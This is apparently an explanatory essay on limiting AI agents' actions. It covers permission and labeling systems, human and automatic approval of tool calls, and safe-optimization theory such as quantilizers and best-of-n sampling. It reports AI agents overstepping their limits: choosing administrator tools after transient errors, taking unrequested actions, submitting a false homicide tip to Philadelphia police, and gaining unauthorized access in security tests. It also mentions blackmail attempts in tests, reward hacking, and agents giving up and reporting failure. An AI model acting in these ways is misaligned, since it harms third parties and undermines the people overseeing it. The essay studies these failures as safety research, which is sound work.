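A label records how sensitive a piece of data is and whether it came from a trusted source. In Agenra, when a tool combines several pieces of data, the result normally gets the highest sensitivity among them, and it counts as trusted only if all of them do. A rule can then allow only public data into an outgoing email. For the hotel assistant, this rule would block an email containing passport details but permit a booking confirmation. Because the rule would apply whatever steps came before the email, nobody would have to review the 248,117 orders.

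The application's developers write the rules, labeling the sources and stating how each tool changes a label. For instance, if a tool removes private fields from a report, the developers can declare its output public, and the software relies on that declaration even if the tool misses a field.

A label alone also doesn't restrict the recipient, so the agent could send a public summary to the wrong person. In Agenra's main example, further rules require the address to come from a particular directory and the text to come from the tool that removes private fields, and they limit the agent to one email. Shivakumar and colleagues found that these rules still let the tool process the wrong document, which another rule could prevent.

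No AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL, which tracks data, but the agent completed 23.2 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks than with no defense and took about 13 times as long. With ToolFence, it took 1.6 times as long. Li and colleagues ran this comparison, so their own system, ToolFence, may have had an advantage. Shah and Kathrotia cite better results for another system, RTBAS, which prevented all targeted attacks on AgentDojo with a small loss of useful work. Wrong refusals affect these figures only when they keep the agent from finishing a task.

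Labels are hard to preserve during long tasks because agents summarize earlier material to save space. If a summary omits the labels, later checks can't use them. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, merging an agent's stored memories kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

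The opposite error is to trust a summary too little. If a summary gets the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted, and the software may refuse legitimate work that depends on it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately.

### Access to part of a resource

An agent that only needs to add a meeting often gets access to the whole calendar. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) divides resources into smaller parts, so a user can let an agent read one month or create events on one day. For each call, the software works out which parts the agent needs and refuses the call unless the user has granted all of them.

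The application's developer defines the parts, and the user grants access to them. If the parts are coarse, the agent gets more access than the task needs. For example, if an agent asks for events from January 1 to February 15, 2026, the developer can treat this as a request for 46 days or round it up to two months. Rounding up makes the user grant access to 59 days when the agent needs only 46.

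A grant can also expand after the user has made it. If the developer later adds working hours to each day in the calendar, an agent that already has access to a day can see those hours.

AC4A hides the parts of a web page that the agent has no permission to see, but leaves visible anything that the configuration doesn't mention. It therefore works like a blocklist for content that the developer overlooked. Users can choose permissions from a menu or have a language model draft them from a description. In one mode, the model grants whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. Sharma and Grossman say this mode isn't secure at all, except that it leaves a record.

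Demonstrations on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking show that the system can control real applications, but they don't measure how many attacks it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks.

### Limiting what an agent can do in one session

Parkinson and colleagues propose limiting combinations directly. One of their rules forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and the power to change things or communicate externally. The software keeps a record of which of these the session has had, even after the agent gives up the access, because the agent may retain what it read. Any agents it starts inherit that record.

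Within these limits, the agent pays for extra access from a budget that refills over time. The price rises as it approaches a forbidden combination, by a factor of

1 / (1 − share of the combination already present)

The factor is 1.5 when one of the three elements is present and 3 when two are. The software refuses to allow the third. The agent sees these factors when it plans, which is meant to discourage it from choosing more powerful tools than it needs. Its owner sets the agent's maximum access, and the organization's security staff decide which combinations are forbidden.

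Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested how well this works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies two main unsolved problems: limiting the combined effect of many calls, and reliably checking each call when the agent makes it.

### When the software asks a person

Rules can't cover every tool call, so in most systems a person sometimes has to decide. Parkinson and colleagues repeat the widely cited figure that users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, which doesn't give the number of users, the period or the method. In August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

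A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A careful reviewer will approve 97% of requests if 97% are harmless, and Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that it was a coding study, and in each session replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than ordinary users to be careful.

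Claude Code's automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It has been the default on most individual and team plans since August 2026, so a model now makes many of the approval decisions that users used to make. It did less well in Anthropic's earlier tests, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

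*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a November 2026 survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, suggests that even careful developers pay less attention to an agent's actions than to its code. The researchers recruited users of coding agents through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions, after removing 122 for reasons such as missing answers, duplicates and failed attention checks, 251 that participants had completed too quickly, and seven after a manual review.

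Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Some of these actions, such as deleting data, can do damage that does not appear in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The survey does not show why, but heavier users may both hear of more problems and see more prompts. The sample was also not representative, and a developer who approved only harmless file reads without looking closely would still count toward the 61%.

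Having people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

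The group that wrote rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but its block rate for unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that judged every action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically. Yan compared complete designs, so the experiment doesn't show which feature caused the difference.

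An approval is safer if it covers only what the person saw. In Agenra, an approval applies to one exact call and expires after one use, so the agent can't change an email after someone has approved it. But the approval prompt also has to show whatever makes the call unusual. An employee who sees only the hotel, the date and the price could approve the livestreamed room without knowing about the camera.

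## Do current AI agents choose permitted actions that nobody pictured?

Permitted calls that a tool list's author didn't picture matter only if agents make them. One reason to expect they usually won't is that most agents run on language models, which first learn by predicting text that people wrote. These models assign high probability to actions that people often describe, such as booking a standard room near a meeting, so their choices should look much like what the author had in mind.

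Later training, however, makes unusual actions more likely, because it rewards whatever scores well on the tasks developers set. Agents also work for long stretches and retry when something fails, which gives them many chances to do something odd.

Even the first expectation can fail. People write about many things they would never do at work, so an action can be typical of the training text and still surprise whoever wrote the allowlist. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced its model's attempts at blackmail in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

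When an agent does something unexpected, there are at least four possible explanations:

- **Optimization:** training or selection favored the action because it scores well.
- **Number of attempts:** the action is rare on any one try, but the agent tried very often.
- **Misunderstanding:** the agent misjudged what the user wanted, what the rules allowed, or whether its surroundings were real.
- **Manipulation:** someone else planted text that led the agent to act.

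### Taking more access than the task needs

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how agents choose among approved tools. They wrote 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including databases, health care and government, and gave the agent six tools for each. Any of the six could complete the task alone, but three had extra privileges, such as administrator access or a way around an approval step. One task is to change an employee's manager. An ordinary tool sends the change through the personnel system, which checks it and notifies people, while a high-access tool writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks.

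The agent had up to five turns, and the first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error. Yang and colleagues counted how often the agent used a high-access tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 used high-access tools mostly after errors. In only 5 tasks it started with one, while in 13 it switched to one after a single ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 it switched after two had failed.

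In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*) ran the same tasks on eight models and added two kinds of guidance. One was an instruction to use the tool with the fewest permissions and to retry at the same level of access after an error. The other was a label in each tool's description that gave its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of tasks in which each model used a high-access tool.

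| Model | As its first call, no guidance | At any point, no guidance | At any point, instruction | At any point, instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.9% | 87.7% | 74.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 87.3% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3% | 77.2% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 70.4% | 71.7% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.0% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 16.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
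| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

These models rarely started with a high-access tool, although an agent picking at random would do so half the time. This fits the expectation that they favor ordinary actions. After errors, five of the eight models used a high-access tool in most tasks. The figures are higher than those of Yang and colleagues partly because they also count cases in which all three ordinary tools had failed once. Even in those cases, the agent didn't need the extra access, because every ordinary tool worked on the second call.

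Labels without the instruction mostly delayed the switch. When Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and moved to a high-access tool. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching to a high-access tool. With both labels and the instruction, it called the first tool again and succeeded. The combination raised the share of all tasks that this model finished without a high-access tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

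Low rates didn't always mean the agent found a better way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, so it completed only about 20% of tasks without guidance. Llama-3.1-8B often called tools that didn't exist.

Repeated attempts can't explain these results, because each model did each task once under each kind of guidance. Parkinson and colleagues also set each model to give its most probable output. After an error, a model's most probable next step was often to use the high-access tool.

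Misunderstanding probably explains part of it. An agent that mistakes a temporary error for a permanent one has a sensible reason to change tools, and the standard instructions allowed it to try alternatives after a failure. But not knowing which tools are powerful seems to be a minor cause, because Qwen3.5-397B still used a high-access tool in 73.0% of tasks with labels alone.

Optimization is also a plausible cause, since rewarding a model for finishing tasks may teach it to choose whatever seems most likely to work. Yang and colleagues weakened the habit in Qwen3-8B by training it on good examples and then rewarding it for finishing with ordinary tools, which lowered its rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. Training models to refuse harmful requests was much less reliable, lowering the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model but raising it from 50.4% to 60.7% in another. These results don't show that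 rewards for finishing tasks created the habit. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training with those rewards.

Nobody tried to manipulate the agents, but one control shows how someone might. When Parkinson and colleagues added each tool's typical response time to its description, DeepSeek-v3.2's early switches to a high-access tool rose from 18.6% to 30.7% of tasks, even though response times had nothing to do with access. Part of the increase arose because the model became more likely to call a tool at all, but a hostile tool supplier could look for wording with a similar effect.

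A high-access tool can still be an ordinary choice. Someone had put all six tools on the list, and an engineer facing a broken personnel system might well use the administrator's console. Neither experiment measured how often people would make the same choice, so the results show that agents choose tools with more access than they need, but not that they choose actions nobody pictured.

### Doing more than the user asked

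*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to that question. It tests coding agents on harmless requests that they could complete without overstepping, and counts the actions that the user never authorized. The test covered 500 tasks, four agent products, six models and roughly 7,500 runs, according to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Unauthorized actions were much more frequent in products that let the agent act freely than in one that asks before continuing.

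Deleting the statement of what the agent was authorized to do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey suggests that the agent had been responding to the statement rather than working out the limits of the task.

This result favors misunderstanding over the other explanations. The test involved no attacker, and 17.1% is far too high a rate for a rare accident. Optimization alone doesn't predict that one sentence would make so much difference, although it could explain why an agent with unclear limits tends to do too much rather than too little. But the agent may not have misunderstood anything. Without the sentence, the user's limits are vague, and a reasonable helper might take some of the extra actions.

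*SNARE* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code took a harmful extra step during a database task. It read the files it needed, then opened a settings file outside the task and copied the address of a live database into its output. The task succeeded, so a test that checked only for success would have missed the problem. *SNARE* searches for scenarios that provoke such behavior, so its results are a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary use.

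### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that an agent had done something its instructions did not rule out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings.

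Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account in more detail. The instructions told Claude never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". Claude wrote in the tip form that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a culprit. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

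The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28. The company notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, or on October 8, according to Anthropic's report. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. They also objected to an AI system presenting a made-up tip as though it came from someone who knew about a homicide.

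The instructions were a blocklist, and they failed as blocklists usually do. Claude may even have followed them closely, since leaving the name and contact fields empty complies with the ban on personal data. Whether a false tip counts as "destructive" is debatable. Someone who considered the rule's purpose would probably say it does, but the word brings to mind deleting files rather than misleading detectives.

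An allowlist of tools might not have helped. Filling in forms is an ordinary part of practicing on web pages, and the list's author would have approved it while picturing search boxes and newsletter sign-ups. Under that reference distribution, submitting a form is common, but using one to submit invented evidence in a murder case is extremely rare.

There is little sign of strong optimization. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but says this view may change. If a grader rewarded completed tasks, submitting the form could have scored better than stopping short, but so could submitting a harmless form on another page. Nothing in Anthropic's published explanation suggests that Claude compared many actions and chose a false tip because it scored highest.

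The number of attempts is at least as good an explanation. Suppose 1 in 100,000 random pages has a form where an invented entry could cause serious trouble, and the agent submits such a form half the time. Over 1,000 pages, the chance of at least one bad submission is 0.5%. Over a million pages, it is 99.3%, even though the agent is no better at searching and no more inclined to do harm. Neither Fortune nor Bot Mutiny reports how many pages Claude visited, so nobody can calculate the real chance from their accounts.

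The most likely explanation is that Claude visited many random pages, eventually reached a sensitive one, and mistook its live police form for practice material. The page invited visitors to send tips, but nothing indicates that anyone wrote the invitation to mislead an AI.

The report also describes Claude models working around restrictions when they couldn't finish a task as given, behavior Anthropic calls "persistence". Those cases look more like optimization than the tip does, because the forbidden route led to something the task required. Anthropic says all the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch such behavior.

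### How many attempts is a lot?

The number of attempts is a good explanation only if the action is rare among the runs where it was possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the rate depends on which runs one counts. After searching roughly 481 million records of its models' work, the company knew of four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, or about one per 120 million records. Most of those records gave Claude no opportunity to gain such access. An earlier search of about 141,000 security-test records, chosen because Claude might have had internet access, had found three of the four incidents, or one per 47,000 records.

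Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded evidence that it was on the real internet, and partly to recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. The biased reasoning is a kind of misunderstanding, while the recklessness is what one would expect if training had focused too narrowly on rewarding success. Both explanations can apply to the same event.

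Sometimes agents take unexpected actions too often for the number of attempts to explain it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. If such actions had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each run, the chance of seeing them in nine or more of 43 runs would be less than one in a quintillion, so something about the model or the test must have made them common. The testers had switched off the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks and deliberately given it internet access, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use.

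### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Incidents come with too many differences at once to show which explanation is right. An experiment could hold the list of permitted actions fixed and change only how hard the agent searches. It might use 500 tasks in a simulated office where mistakes hurt nobody, and proceed as follows:

1. The list's author writes down the actions they expect. Twenty people then do each task with the same tools, which gives 10,000 examples of ordinary use.
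2. For each task, the agent drafts 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 plans, and the software carries out the one with the highest score.
3. In a control group, the agent drafts just as many plans, but the software carries out one at random.
4. The experimenters check how often people took the same kind of action. Reviewers who don't know how the software chose the plan rate its harm.

If optimization causes the effect, the chosen actions should become rarer and more harmful as the number of drafts grows, while those in the control group stay the same. If the number of attempts causes it, the share of harmful actions should be equal in both groups, and only the total should rise as the agent carries out more plans. To test for misunderstanding, the experimenters could repeat the experiment with a clear statement of scope and labels on the tools. To test for manipulation, they could add planted text to some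 of the material the agent reads.

Harm must be counted per action carried out. Suppose 1 draft in 10,000 is harmful. If the software carries out 1,000 random drafts, the chance of at least one harmful action is 9.5%. If it carries out only the best-scoring of 1,000 drafts, and harmful drafts always score highest, the chance is also 9.5%. Someone who knows only that a harmful action occurred can't tell these cases apart. But in the second case the software acted only once, so its single action was almost 1,000 times as likely to be harmful as each action in the first.

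Chosen actions could also become much rarer without becoming more harmful, as with the robot that walked on its elbows. That would be a reason to keep searching. It would be hard to measure precisely how rare the rarest actions are, because many of them would never appear among the 10,000 human examples.

When an agent searches by drafting plans, every draft comes from the same model, so an action the model almost never generates may not appear even in 1,000 drafts. Training on task success is another way to search, and it can make such an action common. A fuller experiment would also compare versions of one model saved at different points in its training, again with the list unchanged.

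The tool-choice test by Yang and colleagues is close to this design. It uses a fixed list of tools, each good enough for the task, so the agent never needs to choose a high-access one. But the test follows one course of action per task instead of varying search strength, and it measures access rather than rarity or harm. The over-optimization experiments with reward models did vary search strength, but their agents only wrote answers and had no tools to do damage with.

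Someone could adapt the tool-choice test by having the agent draft several plans and keeping the fastest. High-access tools always work on the first call, while ordinary ones need a second, so a plan that starts with a high-access tool would be fastest. Kimi K2.5 started with a high-access tool in 2.6% of tasks. If each draft independently had the same 2.6% chance, the fastest of 10 drafts would start with one 23% of the time, and the fastest of 100 would do so 93% of the time, even though the model's habits hadn't changed. If plans were ranked by low access before speed, the same search would almost never choose such a plan.

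## Can the search be kept close to familiar options?

Suppose the fastest of an agent's 100 draft plans starts with an administrator's tool. A developer who doesn't want this can restrict the search without changing the list of tools. The simplest way is to have the agent stop searching once it finds a plan that is good enough. Other methods keep the agent's choices close to the reference distribution by drawing from it or penalizing distance from it.

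### Accepting anything good enough

To satisfice is to accept any option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Suppose the hotel assistant may book any room under $120. The livestreamed room and a standard room near the meeting both pass, so the livestreamed room no longer beats the standard one, but the rule doesn't determine which one the assistant books. If the booking site lists rooms from cheapest to most expensive and the assistant takes the first that passes, it will book the livestreamed room every time, just as it would if it were looking for the lowest price.

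An agent may generate plans, filter them and then work out the details. Yudkowsky objects to satisficing because, if just one of these stages always takes its top-ranked candidate, the result can be extreme even though every other stage accepts anything adequate.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI told to paint one car pink. If it maximizes the chance of success, it may go to extremes for a tiny gain, like an agent that floods a workplace because it was told to fill a cauldron. A looser rule lets the AI carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. This allows a modest plan, but also an extreme one with a 0.99999999 chance. It even allows the AI to build a second AI that maximizes, since that is a reliable way to get the car painted.

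*Mild optimization* therefore proposes that, in addition to having a threshold, the AI should avoid turning itself into a maximizer or creating one. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes SatisfIA, a project that builds agents whose goals are constraints to satisfy rather than scores to maximize. Such an agent still needs a way to choose among the options that satisfy its constraints.

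### Taylor's quantilizer

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the q-quantilizer, which ranks all options by score and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference distribution, meaning how often people ordinarily choose each option. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to those frequencies. If q is 1, it imitates ordinary behavior. As q approaches zero, it tends toward picking the highest-scoring option that people ever choose.

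Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the proof that this limits harm. Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the reference distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Every option in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. An option on the boundary may gain less, and all the others drop to zero. So for every option,

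Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that option a causes, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary choices

Suppose 1 ordinary booking in 10,000 ends in a serious failure, such as a traveler with nowhere to sleep. If the assistant draws from the top 1% of ordinary bookings, at most 1 in 100 of its bookings will fail, and the rate is that high only if every failure lies in the top 1%. This limit holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful or why. An assistant that always takes the highest-scoring booking has no such limit, because that booking may be a failure.

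A smaller q raises the average score but loosens the limit. Suppose savings on ordinary bookings, measured relative to their average, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50. The score measures savings correctly but leaves out hidden losses, such as lost privacy, which average 50 cents per ordinary booking.

| Fraction q | Average savings | Hidden loss, at worst | Guaranteed average value |
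|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 10% | $88 | $5 | $83 |
| 3% | $113 | $17 | $97 |
| 1% | $133 | $50 | $83 |
| 0.1% | $168 | $500 | −$332 |

The best guarantee comes from drawing from about the top 3%. Beyond that, the worst-case loss grows faster than the savings.

Taylor also proved that no method offers a better guarantee of this kind. Suppose a method picks some option more than 1/q times as often as people do. If all the hidden harm lies in that option, the method multiplies the ordinary harm by more than 1/q. A quantilizer gives the top-ranked options as much probability as the 1/q limit allows and gives the rest none, which produces the highest average score of any method that stays within the limit.

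Subtracting a penalty for unusualness from each option's score and picking the highest scorer does not give the same protection. *When to use quantilization* points out that this usually leads to one fixed choice, and all the hidden harm may lie in that choice. An assistant that books the same rare room every night is booking it far more often than it was booked before, however large the penalty was.

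The guarantee also requires that hidden effects be harmful or neutral. If they can also be very good, huge gains might almost cancel out huge losses, leaving an average loss of 50 cents. A quantilizer could then keep the bookings with the losses and discard those with the gains. Carey shows that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee. When losses have a limit but gains don't, either imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee.

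### Three games with a misleading score

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was deliberately misleading. In the first, the agent had to drive a car to a finish line, but its score measured how far right it was. In the second, a robot had to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers raised the score but counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations, such as the top 1% of 3,835 attempts at hopping.

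Agents that maximized the score did badly on the real task in all three games. One parked the car on the hill to the right of its starting point, and another leaned forward until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than these agents in every game, but they clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, with q at 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. An approximate quantilizer can fall short of the guarantee because it works from only a sample of the reference distribution and copies it imperfectly.

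### Where the reference distribution comes from

The limit on harm is only as reliable as the estimate of the ordinary failure rate. If 1,000 bookings pass without a failure, the ordinary rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, and the limit for the top 1% would be 100 times that, or 30%.

Old records can also mislead. Suppose 5% of employees sort the booking site by price and take the first result. That makes it an ordinary action, and a 1% quantilizer may choose it every time if it has the highest score. The firm's records may show that this never caused trouble, but if they end before the inn installed its camera, they don't show what sorting by price leads to now.

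This also affects the risk that a quantilizer will build a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the reference distribution. The argument is weaker when people routinely hand decisions to software that maximizes.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a way to combine several reference distributions when nobody knows which of them are safe. For each possible output, the method adds up only the lowest probabilities that the distributions assign. Suppose the livestreamed room makes up 1 in 100 bookings at one office and 1 in a million at two others. If the method counts the two lowest probabilities, the first office's habit has almost no influence. The method proposes outputs one at a time until it accepts one, and gives no answer if it has accepted none after a set number of rounds.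 It aims for a risk comparable to that of the safest distributions in the group, so it offers little protection against a flaw they all share. It also suppresses good options that only one office has discovered.

### Many decisions in a row

A small risk per decision adds up over many decisions. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per booking, the chance of at least one failure in 300 bookings is 3%. At the quantilizer's limit of 1 in 100, the chance is 95%.

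Harm that depends on a combination of steps is a greater problem. Suppose an agent makes six tool calls, each drawn from the top 10% of ordinary calls. Each call can be up to ten times as common as in ordinary use, so a particular sequence of six can be up to a million times as common. A sequence that employees perform once in a million sessions, such as reading passport details and then emailing them outside the firm, could then happen in every session, even though each step is fairly normal.

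The developer can instead apply the quantilizer to whole plans. If the agent draws from the top 10% of six-step plans, no plan becomes more than ten times as common as it is in ordinary behavior. But if that selection is spread evenly over six independent steps, it amounts to drawing from about the top 68% at each step, so the agent gains little over ordinary behavior. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

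### What the guarantee costs

A quantilizer gives up good unusual options along with bad ones. A 1% quantilizer based on Go players' habits would play AlphaGo's Move 37, a 1-in-10,000 choice, at most once in 100 opportunities, even if it ranked the move as the best available. Arbital raises the same concern about the long run, that a quantilizer will tend to miss very good outcomes if they are improbable as things stand.

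*Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* discusses a variation that also discards the highest-scoring options, as a cautious buyer might reject abnormally low tenders. For example, an agent could draw from the options between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles. This raises the general limit on harm only slightly, from 100 to 101 times the ordinary rate, and if most disasters lie above the 99.99th percentile, the agent avoids them. According to one reply, this works when actions at the 99th percentile are good enough, as they might be for stacking blocks.

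Someone who knew the exact distribution of errors, as in the example of flattering hotel listings, could calculate the best percentile to choose. The same discussion warns that this calculation can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the errors. Arbital raises a similar concern about any definition of mild optimization, since a strong search may exploit a loophole in the definition that permits a lot of optimization.

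### How far does the best of n drafts stray?

Best-of-n sampling has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The chosen draft can't do more harm than all n drafts would do together, and their expected total is n times the expected harm of one. If 1 draft in 10,000 is harmful, the best of 100 is harmful at most 1% of the time. Kimi K2.5 started with a high-access tool in 2.6% of tasks, so the fastest of 10 drafts would start with one at most 26% of the time, close to the 23% calculated earlier.

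The quantilizer still has a slight advantage, because its pick from the top 1% ranks on average at the 99.5th percentile, while the best of 100 drafts ranks at about the 99th. But best-of-n is easier to use, because the software only has to draw samples and doesn't need the whole distribution.

Researchers usually measure the effect of best-of-n differently, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each pick has a ratio, which is its probability under the new way of choosing divided by its probability under the reference distribution. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the new picks, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

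To calculate it for best-of-n, let v be a draft's rank under the reference distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draft is equally likely to have any rank, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. The best of n has density n × vⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore ln n + (n − 1) × ln v. Over the winners' ranks, ln v averages −1/n, so the distance is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

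This is the square of the d in Gao and colleagues' formula.

| Drafts compared | KL divergence | Limit on harm, relative to one draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 10 times |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100 times |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 times |
| 6,000 | 7.70 | 6,000 times |

The formula is exact only when ties are impossible. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper bound when ties can occur. For example, if the best booking is also the one that employees choose 40% of the time, the best of 100 drafts will almost certainly be that booking. The true distance is then ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, while the formula gives 3.62.

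A search can stay close to familiar options, as measured by KL divergence, and still make harm much more likely. Increasing the number of drafts from 100 to 6,000 roughly doubles the divergence but multiplies the limit on harm by 60. The divergence is an average of logarithms, so a rare disaster can become far more common without changing it much.

Developers can also adjust how hard the optimizer searches. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which varies the number of drafts at random, and HedgeTune, a method for finding the setting past which true value starts to fall. In its experiments, hedging this way did significantly better than standard best-of-n with little extra computation. But developers need some measurement of true value to find that setting.

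### Penalizing distance during training

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they commonly subtract a penalty for its distance from a reference model, usually the same model before this training. The training then maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a penalty on each option, this one applies to the whole pattern of choices, so the best solution spreads its choices out. It multiplies each option's ordinary probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

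In the hotel example with normal errors, the penalized optimum with β at $50 raises the average score by $50 and the average true value by $18. With β at $10, the increases are $250 and $90. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors and true values are independent and light-tailed, and true values have no upper limit, the true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

Heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty useless. Suppose again that the chance of a listing overstating its room's value by more than x dollars is (10/x)³. An assistant could almost always book exactly as people do, but occasionally pick a listing with an enormous error.

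| Errors it looks for | Share of its bookings | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10,000 | 1% | About $150 | 0.15 |
| Over $100,000 | 0.1% | About $150 | 0.020 |
| Over $1,000,000 | 0.01% | About $150 | 0.0024 |

The average true value doesn't improve, because the errors are independent of it. With normal errors, a divergence of 0.0024 could raise the average score by only about $3.50. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed score, some way of choosing makes the average score as high as one likes while keeping the divergence as close to zero as one likes. This is possible because, as the favored scores get more extreme, the required increase in their probability shrinks faster than the logarithmic factor in the divergence grows.

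Million-dollar errors are unrealistic for hotel rooms, and a cap on the score would rule them out. The result also doesn't show that training will find such a solution. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the score and the distance will more likely both keep growing, which may still raise true value. They are more worried about training that holds the distance at a fixed target. A model can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, while letting its other answers get worse to make room for them. This argument rests on a simple theoretical model rather than measurements.

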